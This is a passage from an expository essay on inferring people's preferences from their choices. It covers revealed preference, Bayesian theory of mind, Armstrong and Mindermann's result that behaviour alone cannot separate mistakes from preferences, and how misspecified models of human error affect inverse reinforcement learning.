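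The reward may include more than winning the point. In *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, Dupuy (2026) uses records from the same public project to study how much risk players take with their serves. A safer serve is more likely to land in, but also more likely to lead to a long rally. Most players serve more cautiously than they would if they cared only about winning the point. Dupuy assumes that they maximise perfectly and infers that they enjoy winning long rallies. The estimated weight on this enjoyment is positive for 119 of 151 players, and statistically distinguishable from zero for 76 of them. This preference lowers players' chance of winning a point on serve by about 0.4 percentage points, which adds up to a loss of about $33,000 in expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

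Anderson and colleagues hold what players want fixed and let their beliefs vary, while Dupuy holds beliefs fixed and lets what players want vary. They study different decisions, so both could be right, but a player who overestimates how often a riskier serve would miss would also serve too cautiously. A coach could help settle this by showing players their own figures. If they then took more risks, their caution probably came from a false belief. If they understood the figures and kept serving as cautiously, Dupuy's explanation would be more plausible.

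### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Cognitive scientists have tried to infer both at once. Rawat and Rust describe a line of work by Chris Baker and colleagues on how people understand one another's actions. In these models, an observer imagines how someone would plan given various desires and beliefs, some of them false, and asks which combination best explains what the person did. The models are known as Bayesian theory of mind, and they use Bayes' rule:

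P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The last term is the prior, which is how probable the observer thought each combination was before seeing the action.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can for tuna. Suppose that shoppers misread a can 5% of the time, and that one shopper in ten who comes to this shelf wants anchovies while the others want tuna. The probability that Ben wants anchovies is then

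(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.68

If the observer has heard that Ben hates anchovies, and so starts with only a 1% chance that he wants them, seeing his action raises that probability to only 0.16. The same action can therefore lead observers with different prior beliefs to opposite conclusions.

Observing more behaviour can help. If Ben reads the label carefully before he puts the can in his basket, the chance that he has misread it might fall to one in a thousand. Even the observer who had heard that he hates anchovies would then put the probability that he wants them at 0.91. Repeated purchases also help if each misreading is a separate accident. Three cans bought on three visits would take that observer from 0.01 to 0.99. But if Ben wrongly believes that this brand sells only tuna, and stores the cans unopened, he will make the same mistake every time, and the observer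 will learn nothing more from the later cans. The observer therefore has to decide which kind of error is likely before treating repeated purchases as further evidence.

### When beliefs don't carry over

Kőszegi and Rabin's method relies on a similar decision. They infer the woman's beliefs from her bets for money and use those beliefs to interpret her gambles for fruit. Suppose she believes in the gambler's fallacy when she bets for money, but thinks that streaks continue when she gambles for fruit. After three heads, she would expect another head in the fruit gamble, and the gamble she chose pays apples on heads. The same choices would then show that she likes apples more than oranges.

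This is unlikely when both gambles use the same coin on the same afternoon. It is a bigger concern when an economist measures beliefs in a laboratory and uses them to interpret pension choices. Measuring the belief in the situation where it matters is safer. The woman could bet a small sum on the same flip that decides her fruit, and the driver could bet on whether the bridge will be jammed tomorrow.

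Bets can mislead when people already have something at stake. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of an investor who would be poorer after a stock market crash and would therefore value an extra dollar more. Suppose that she thinks a crash has a probability of 0.3, and that a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if it happened. In the betting procedure described above, her best cutoff is

(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7) = 0.46

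An economist who takes this figure as her belief will think she is far more pessimistic than she is. To correct the figure, the economist has to know how much she values money in each case, but that is the kind of preference the bet was supposed to help reveal.

The method also needs some situations in which people don't make mistakes, so that their choices show their preferences directly. Researchers must also assume which situations those are, and this assumption matters most for mistakes of planning and self-control.

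### Beliefs as part of the options

Thoma herself defends the view that preferences are patterns in choice. In reply to the argument from belief, she says that economists need to consider a person's beliefs only to describe her options correctly. She proposes that the description match what the person believes about each option. It should also include any feature if the person's choice depends on whether she believes it is present. Under this description, Sam chose between eating a spoonful of what she took to be avocado and leaving it. Her choice reveals a preference for eating avocado, and the economist needs no theory of what motivated her.

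The second rule makes it hard to leave motives out altogether. Sam believes many things about the spoonful, including that it is green, that it is on a steel spoon and that it is avocado. If only the last belief affects what she does, only that belief belongs in the description. The natural explanation would be that she cares about the taste and not about the spoon. An economist who sorts the features in this way is using information about her preferences, even without mentioning them.

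Thoma could answer that an economist can find out by experiment which features matter to Sam's choices, without explaining why they matter. The economist could offer Sam the same paste on a plastic spoon, then tell her that it is wasabi, and see which change puts her off. But the experiment works only if Sam believes what the economist tells her, and her choice alone won't show whether she does. If she goes on eating, she may like wasabi after all, or she may think the economist is joking.

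## Can behaviour alone separate a mistake from a preference?

Even an observer who knows exactly what a person believes can misread her choices. Suppose a woman can have a chocolate bar or an apple every afternoon, knows what both taste like, and always takes the chocolate. She may like chocolate more and choose accordingly. She may like the apple more but always choose what she likes less. Or she may have no preference and take the chocolate out of habit. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that nothing in her behaviour can rule out the second explanation, however absurd it sounds.

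They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, the procedure that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, along with her biases, forgetfulness and limited foresight. The observer sees only what the two produce together, her policy:

π = p(R)

Most methods described so far fix the planner in advance. Rust assumed that Zurcher always made the best choice, and Bayesian IRL assumes softmax errors. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can learn without any such assumption.

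### Every reward function fits

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π.

The problem remains even if the observer considers it cheating to use a planner that ignores what the person wants. For any reward function R, another planner could return her observed policy π for R and the best possible policy for every other reward function, and it would fit her behaviour equally well. Unless the observer restricts the planner, her behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

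This matters to anyone who wants to act on her behalf. Suppose that a machine chooses the woman's snacks. The regret of a policy, Reg(π, R), is how much reward it loses compared with the best policy for R. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with unreliable reward signals:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

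Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible across all policies and reward functions. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the most the machine can lose on one snack is 2, by handing over chocolate worth −1 when the apple is worth 1. A machine that always gives her chocolate could lose the full 2. One that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in the worst case, and the bound shows that no policy has a smaller worst-case loss. The bound applies to a machine that can't rule out any reward function, and it doesn't imply that a large loss is likely.

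### Why watching her elsewhere doesn't help

In the ferry example, the observer could reject a reward function by waiting for fog. That worked because the observer knew how the passenger planned and assumed she planned the same way in any weather. Without that knowledge, the observer can adjust the assumed planner to fit each new observation.

Suppose that the shop starts charging for chocolate while the apple stays free. The woman buys chocolate at £2 but takes the apple when the price goes up to £5. All three explanations can account for this, if the apple has a reward of 0:

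| Explanation | Chocolate at £2 | Chocolate at £5 | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes chocolate, dislikes paying | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 5 = −2 | Takes the higher reward |
| Dislikes chocolate, likes paying | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 + 5 = 2 | Takes the lower reward |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Follows a rule to buy chocolate below £3 |

The explanations also predict the same choice at every other price. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the woman's complete policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so the observer would learn nothing more by watching her.

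The theorem still applies if the observer asks her what she likes, because her answers are also behaviour. If she says she loves chocolate, the observer can suppose that her planner makes her say the opposite of what she feels.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists face a similar problem whenever they fit a curve to data, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. They usually prefer the simplest curve. The perverse chooser seems needlessly complicated, so we might expect the same preference to rule her out.

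Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. They then consider three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy π but tell the observer nothing useful about what the person wants:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else;
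- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

Every compatible pair, not just the first, contains in some form a huge list of everything the woman would ever do, because applying the pair's planner to its reward function produces her policy. Suppose the shortest program for her policy is a million bits long, and the instruction to apply a planner to a reward function takes 100 bits. Then every compatible pair must be at least 999,900 bits long, because adding the instruction to a shorter pair would give a program for the policy of less than a million bits. If it takes another 100 bits to turn the policy into the first degenerate pair, that pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long. It is therefore at most 200 bits longer than the simplest compatible pair, and the same reasoning applies to the other two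 degenerate pairs.

A second result applies to whichever explanation seems right to us. If a planner p and a reward function R fit her behaviour, so do the opposite reward function −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before applying p, because the two reversals cancel. They add almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity gives the observer little reason to think that R describes what she wants and −R does not. Control engineers, for example, often minimise a cost function where others maximise a reward function, and neither program need be longer.

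Both results depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann prove them for languages that, like ordinary ones, can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner, reversing a sign and finding the largest number in a list. But someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. The shortest programs for the same pair in any two languages differ in length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

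Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't single out the sensible pair of planner and reward function, because a planner that just returns the policy is as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't single it out either. That would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses the first in some situations and the second in the rest.

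### The part that remains a conjecture

These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann offer three arguments that the sensible pair is more complicated, but they call this a conjecture.

They first argue that a sensible pair must contain a great deal of detail about human error. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible pair would have to specify how large this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because under them the person's regret is the same at every step.

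The second argument is that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in a famous puzzle about gambles. The respondents disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair would therefore have to include information about whose judgement it follows. Finally, philosophers and scientists have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

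This does not settle the question, because the sensible pair's complexity has to be compared with the policy's, which is also extremely high. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may work by computing what she wants and how she goes about getting it. If so, the sensible pair would be about as short as any other, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer.

Even a slight difference in complexity could decide the question, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. Twenty extra bits make an explanation about a million times less probable, and the 200 bits in the example would make the degenerate pair practically impossible. The claim that simplicity favours a degenerate explanation therefore depends on the conjecture. One point in the conjecture's favour is that nobody has found a short way to calculate the size of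 each of a person's biases from her behaviour. The argument about opposite reward functions is stronger, because it applies even if the sensible pair turns out to be the simplest.

### Redescribing mistakes as tastes

Economists reached a similar conclusion by keeping the planner rational and letting the reward function vary. They would normally assume that the woman gets the same satisfaction from an apple whether or not she could have had chocolate. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) drop this assumption in *Choices, situations, and happiness*. They write h(x | X) for her happiness when she chooses x from the set of options X, and call her rational if she always picks the option with the highest h.

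Any record of a person's choices is consistent with her being rational and with any set of options, Z, being the one that makes her happiest. Suppose her happiness depends on both the option she chooses and the set she chooses it from. It could be 1 for whatever she chooses from each set and 0 for everything else, which makes all her choices rational. Adding 2 to every option when she faces Z doesn't change which option in Z is best, so her choices remain rational. But she now gets 3 when she faces Z and 1 when she faces any other set.

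It follows that a model in which people make mistakes always has a fully rational double. Suppose that the woman takes chocolate when a shop sells both snacks, but a questionnaire shows that she is happier in a shop that sells only apples. An economist could say that she makes a mistake, or that the sight of chocolate torments her and giving in is the least unpleasant response:

| Her happiness when she eats | Mistake | Temptation |
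|---|---|---|
| an apple, with no chocolate on sale | 3 | 3 |
| chocolate, with both on sale | 2 | 2 |
| an apple, with both on sale | 3 | 1 |

A shopper's choice between shops may not separate a mistake from a preference. If she keeps going to the shop that also sells chocolate, she may wrongly expect to resist it, or she may know that she won't but hate to admit that she needs to avoid it. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that behaviour in simple settings can't distinguish these two explanations.

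The models differ only on what would happen if she took the apple when chocolate was also available, which she never does. Kőszegi and Rabin doubt that any data could settle this question, and they don't think it matters much for welfare economics, which compares situations. A council deciding whether a school shop should sell chocolate can ignore it, because she is better off with the apple-only shop under both models. But a friend who picks up an apple for her in the shop that sells both needs an answer. If being handed the apple feels the same as choosing it, the friend makes her happier under one model and less happy under the other.

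Kőszegi and Rabin don't take every rational double seriously. A double of the woman who believes in the gambler's fallacy needs more than a taste for betting against streaks. To match the theory's conclusion about her welfare, an economist must also assume that betting is better for her before she has seen any flips. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer the fallacy as an explanation because it predicts her choices in new situations. That is a good reason when the economist still has choices to predict, but it doesn't apply in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, where the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

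### Goal inference with unlimited data

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar position in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of experiences. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this problem "easy" because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thinks it remains wide open.

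Christiano points out that a perfect model of a person would only enable a machine to imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine must discard some parts of her behaviour. Researchers usually improve a model by making it predict better, but this doesn't identify which parts to discard, because her mistakes are in the data along with everything else she does. Christiano therefore calls the model of her errors "the main affair", and he doubts that writing one down would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

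He accepts that IRL works in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. A machine can learn to drive this way, but he doesn't expect it to learn how to design a city or run a company. Most people agree on what counts as a mistake in driving, but they are much less likely to agree about a city, where one resident may see a quiet street as the purpose of the plan and another as a waste of land.

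Christiano argues that the task is difficult but does not prove it impossible. His argument also covers more than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because he would accept any reasonable representation of what the person wants, whether or not it is a reward function.

### Where the missing assumption comes from

People constantly judge that others are acting against their own wishes, and their judgments often match. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem still applies to people, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as approximately rational, and behaviour alone can't establish them. They need not be moral principles. One example is "people usually choose what they like", which is enough to rule out the perverse chocolate eater.

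Agreement shows that people have such assumptions, which researchers could try to identify. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions are true, since people who share a mistaken assumption will also agree.

Assuming a little rationality does not always separate a mistake from a preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, he can infer the best action in each state but generally not how the learner ranks the others. To limit the error in the whole estimated reward function, he needs a stronger assumption, such as the softmax rule. Strictly applied, that rule requires the learner to know the value of every action perfectly, which is unrealistic for people with limited reasoning. Even the weaker assumption gives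 the wrong answer for the smoker, because she lights a cigarette nearly every evening and the observer would infer that smoking is her best option, when she thinks it the worst.

Some assumptions about the planner can conflict with the data. In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioral Datasets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2009) use a "distortion function", which plays much the same role as a planner. It lists all the rankings a person might display given their true ranking. Suppose that a café menu lists apple, banana and chocolate in that order. On Mondays a customer chooses chocolate if it is available and otherwise the apple. On Fridays he chooses the apple if it is available and otherwise chocolate. Rubinstein and Salant consider a customer who reads down the menu and takes the first item that is good enough, with standards that vary from day to day. If nothing is good enough, he takes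 the best available item. The choices fit this account and imply that he likes chocolate most, because on Mondays he passes over the apple to get it. They rule out a version in which he takes the last item when nothing is good enough, because he would then choose the banana over the apple on Mondays.

But if he reads the menu from the bottom up, the same choices imply that he likes the apple most, since on Fridays he passes over the chocolate to get it. Both accounts fit all his choices, so the observer still needs to know how he reads menus.

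An observer can also learn about the planner from cases in which the reward is known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result and train a neural network on behaviour paired with the correct rewards. The network learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit model of error. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, it inferred the goal as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when they were very poor. The method requires people to behave the same way in training and in use. For example, researchers could pay volunteers to collect apples, record how often they took chocolate by mistake, and use the results to interpret the woman's choices, but they would be assuming that she makes the same errors when nobody has given her a goal.

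Evidence from inside the mind might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a hand that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and she calls, so they show their cards and the winner takes the money. She may want to win and think Bob probably has a weaker hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is high or when it is low. The engineer would have to be sure that the number is an estimate of winning, which is much harder to establish in a brain.

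Two papers argue that any solution must bring in values from outside the observed behaviour. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that revealed preferences mix values with addiction, impulse and social pressure, and argues that separating them requires normative concepts that aren't part of the preferences. *The Specification Trap* (2025) appeals to David Hume's argument that facts alone never imply what ought to be. It adds that even assuming a person's values take the form of a utility function is a normative commitment.

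Armstrong and Mindermann also present their theorem as an instance of Hume's argument, but the comparison may go too far. Whether Alice wants to win is a fact about Alice, even if her call doesn't reveal it, and an observer could discover it without deciding what she ought to want. The smoker is a harder case. A neuroscientist might find one process in her brain that drives her towards the cigarette and another that drives her to throw the packet away. Even a complete description of both would not settle which one represents what she wants and which is interference. Christiano suspects that the eventual answer from cognitive science will be that the question "wasn't well defined".

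## What happens when the assumed model of human error is wrong?

If behaviour alone can't show which choices are mistakes, an observer has to assume a model of human error, and no such model will be exactly right. Most IRL methods assume softmax noise, which treats errors as random. But many human errors are systematic, so they don't average out as the observer collects more data.

Suppose a slice of cake gives a woman +4 on the day she eats it and −6 the next day, when she feels sick. Her present bias makes her count every payoff after today at half its value. At the canteen counter, the cake is worth 4 − 3 = 1 to her, so she eats it. If the canteen asks for orders a day ahead, both payoffs lie in the future, so the cake is worth ½ × (4 − 6) = −1 and she doesn't order it.

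An observer who sees her only at the counter and leaves the bias out of the model will infer that she likes cake on balance. An observer who knows about the bias can use both choices. Under the softmax rule with a scale of 1, she takes the cake 73% of the time at the counter and orders it 27% of the time. If a is the pleasure and b is the sickness, these figures give a − ½b = 1 and ½(a − b) = −1, so a is 4 and b is 6. This observer therefore infers that she judges cake to be a net loss of 2.

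The observer can reach this conclusion without knowing the exact size of the bias. If the observer thinks she counts later payoffs at 80% of their value, he or she will infer from the same choices a pleasure of 10 and a sickness of 11.25. Both estimates are badly wrong, but they still make cake a net loss.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a similar bias into a program that infers preferences. Their agents discount hyperbolically, so a payoff d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k is the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and one step a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the agent prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the agent prefers to wait the extra day for the larger sum.

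To plan ahead, such an agent must also predict its own choices. A "naive" agent expects to keep its present priorities, while a "sophisticated" agent knows how they will change. Evans and colleagues imagine two people walking to lunch in a town with a vegetarian café and two doughnut shops. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth, who has similar tastes but is sophisticated, takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

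The program uses Bayes' rule to compare combinations of tastes, beliefs, noise and bias. It infers from Alice's walk that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set off towards it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may instead have made her detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed.

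In another test, the program's input was three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. It estimated a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues then compared the program with human judges. They told 120 people that the walker knew all about the restaurants, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. These people rated temptation the best explanation of both Alice's and Beth's routes. Other participants, who had none of this information, wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. They favoured tastes and false beliefs over temptation, and their three leading explanations matched the program's.

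The comparison is weaker for the three trips. Of 50 people, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, which is close to the program's 0.59 but also close to an even split. The result still suggests that many people don't simply count choices. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement.

### Learning the errors from data

Adding the wrong bias to the model can make its inferences worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

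Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They had to assume something about the planner because of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions: either the observer knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks, or the person is close to optimal.

They tested both versions on simulated people moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. There were six kinds of people: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident about where their moves would take them, and underconfident. Each kind came with and without softmax noise. A neural network played the part of the planner. In the version with known rewards, it learned from 7,000 examples and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other version,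 it first learned to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted its planner and its estimates of the rewards together. The researchers measured how much of the possible reward an optimal agent would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards:

| What the observer does | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| Assumes softmax noise | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
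| Learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without the optimal start, the network was the best method for predicting what an optimal person would do on new grids with the walls moved. It was right 72.4% of the time, against 63.6% with the optimal start, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

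Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's approximations lowered performance more than learning the biases raised it. This is true when the simulated people act without noise. For overconfident people, an exact calculation that wrongly treated them as rational achieved 97.5%, while the network trained on known rewards achieved 82.1%. With noise, however, the exact calculation fell below 9% for the same people, and its average over all the simulated people was 71.9%, lower than for either learned planner.

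These losses reflect the neural planners of 2019. The later network of Schwarzer and colleagues does not have to approximate a planner, but it still needs examples with known rewards, so better engineering has not removed the assumption.

### When a wrong model still finds the best action

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in the assumed model leave the inferred reward usable. They consider an observer who has unlimited data but assumes a different model from the one the person follows.

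Their most encouraging theorem is about the version of the softmax rule used in Bayesian IRL, which applies to ordinary action values. An observer who assumes this rule will infer a reward function with the right optimal policies, whatever the exact pattern of errors, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

For example, a canteen serves three dishes with rewards of 3, 1 and 0. A customer takes the best dish with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks at random from all three, so he takes the best dish 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. An observer who assumes softmax noise infers rewards of 2.08, 0 and 0. These rewards identify the customer's favourite dish, but if it runs out, the observer can't tell which of the other two he would prefer. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer can rank all policies correctly only if the model is right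 about everything except, possibly, the amount of softmax noise.

Assuming the wrong noise level only rescales the inferred rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also bounds how far an expert whose noise level differs from the assumed one falls short of the best policy by the observer's standard. The bound grows with the square of the mismatch, so increasing the error in the noise level from 10% to 20% quadruples the bound.

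The cake eater doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition. Refusing is her best action at the counter if we judge by the undiscounted total, but she takes the cake 73% of the time.

### A hundredth of a discount factor

Skalse and Abate also prove that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities, none of the standard models guarantees a reward function with the right optimal policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a slightly wrong discount factor can do a great deal of harm, although in 2022 they had expected it to do little.

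The loans that make up a shaping function cancel out only at the discount factor used to calculate them. Suppose the ferry passenger's true discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.91. The observer can't rule out a shaping function of 0 on the mainland and −1,000 on the island from her choices. At 0.91, this function makes no difference to what she should do. At 0.9, it takes 10 from the value of every day that ends on the island, or 100 in total for someone who moves there for good. The move was worth only about 8 without the shaping function, so the observer may infer a reward function that implies she should stay at home.

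Skalse and Abate measure such errors on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Even a slight difference between the assumed and actual discount factors can produce an error of 0.5 in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The same is true of slight errors in the assumed transition probabilities.

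These are worst cases, and they depend on reward functions that an observer might be able to rule out. If the observer of the ferry knew that staying on the mainland and returning to it both have a reward of 0, then assuming 0.91 would lead them to infer rewards of −1.02 for the outward crossing and 0.98 for a day on the island, instead of −1 and 1. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward function isn't excluded.

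Their scale also heavily penalizes mistakes about weak preferences. A woman who prefers fish to pasta by 0.01 chooses fish 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers pasta by the same amount chooses fish 49.75% of the time. Mistaking one woman for the other counts as the largest possible error, though neither would much mind getting the wrong dish.

Even the right model of discounting may not be enough to infer what is good for someone. The cake eater's behaviour at the counter shows only that a − ½b = 1. A pleasure of 4 followed by a sickness of 6 fits, but so does a pleasure of 1 with no sickness, which would make cake a net gain. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this result for tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. In almost all such tasks, a hyperbolic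 discounter's behaviour fits reward functions that imply different best choices for someone who discounts at a constant rate. The cake eater's advance orders revealed whether cake was a net gain only because the observer assumed that cake has the same effects whether or not she orders it ahead.

### Small errors in ordinary cases

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about the errors that observers are likely to make in practice. They too construct a case in which the observer's estimate of a person's reward can be wildly wrong, but they consider such a person unlikely to exist. In this case, actions vary continuously, as when a driver turns a wheel, and the person behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts, except for sharp peaks of probability at the actions the observer recorded.

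Under two assumptions, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's

The divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and c describes how sharply choice probabilities respond to changes in the reward. The bound shrinks in proportion as the model of the person improves.

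One assumption is that a single set of reward parameters fits the data best, which rules out the shaping problem. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real applications. The other assumption is a smoothness condition. Hong and colleagues explain it as meaning, roughly, that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again.

Beth could violate this condition if the town had only one doughnut shop. When doughnuts hardly appeal to her, she takes the short route past the shop to the café. When they appeal to her more, she takes the detour. When they appeal to her so much that she would choose them even in advance, she takes the short route again, but to buy doughnuts.

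Hong and colleagues tested their prediction in three small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, cared too little about the future, misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly. Small errors in the assumed model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. Each experiment had only one unknown number, either the reward at a goal or the position of the pad, so none could reveal the ambiguities that worry Skalse and Abate.

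The researchers also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these players, then changed the observer's model step by step from a near-optimal pilot to this imitation. The estimate of the pad's position kept improving, and the error never jumped. The absence of jumps is the useful finding, because the final estimate was bound to be good once the model matched the behaviour exactly.

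### Biases that reveal more

A person's bias can even help the observer. Suppose a cake causes a later sickness of 6. A woman without present bias would refuse it whether its pleasure was 4 or 2, so the observer couldn't infer the pleasure from her refusal. A woman who halves later payoffs would value the cake at 4 − 3 = 1 if its pleasure was 4 and at 2 − 3 = −1 if it was 2. She would probably eat it in the first case and refuse it in the second, so her choice gives the observer evidence of how much she likes the cake.

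In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how biases affect reward inference by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, an optimistic agent overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a short-sighted one looks only a few steps ahead. The researchers simulated each bias at various strengths in 20 random MDPs with ten states and two actions. They then calculated how much probability an observer who knew the bias would give to the true reward function, out of 64 possibilities. With 30 observed steps, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some strength at which the observer learned more than from a perfectly rational agent. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

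In a driving simulation, an observer had to infer which of four equally likely reward functions a driver had, so the observer's uncertainty started at log 4, or 1.386. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced this uncertainty by only 0.004, because the driver merged between two other cars under every reward function. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead reduced it by 0.696, about half, because this driver left the road to overtake when the reward function gave enough weight to speed, and merged otherwise.

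The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues assumed softmax noise for agents with other biases, the observer often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. A wrong model can make an observer confident in the wrong reward function, which is worse than being unsure. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound, which allows a large error when the model is far from the behaviour.

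In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed softmax noise. An observer with only an approximate model of short-sightedness also did better, treating it as steep discounting when the agent actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

Researchers have continued to refine these models. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) includes attention in its model of how people plan, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets foresight vary with the situation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* criticises earlier models of bias for assuming that a person's policy never changes, when people often learn while acting.

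### Which choice is the mistake?

Chan and colleagues say they studied simulated people because scoring an inference about a real person requires knowing her true reward function, and finding that out requires assuming something about her biases. Researchers can avoid this circularity by giving people a goal, as in Lunar Lander, but the cake eater has no assigned goal.

Her choices also fit a model with a different bias. Suppose cake gives her +4 today and −3 tomorrow, and she counts both days equally. But when she orders ahead, she isn't hungry and imagines only half the pleasure. The cake is worth 4 − 3 = 1 to her at the counter and 2 − 3 = −1 a day ahead, as before, so she makes the same choices with the same probabilities. In this model, however, cake is a net gain of 1, and her mistake is to refuse it.

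The observer can still look for a choice that separates the two models. On the morning after, the sickness is no longer in the future, so present bias doesn't shrink it. If she would accept an immediate unpleasantness of 5 to get rid of the sickness, its unpleasantness is more likely to be 6 than 3. Detailed error models are useful partly because observers can use them to devise tests like this. With these models, observers replace the general assumption that people are nearly rational with narrower assumptions, some of which they can check.

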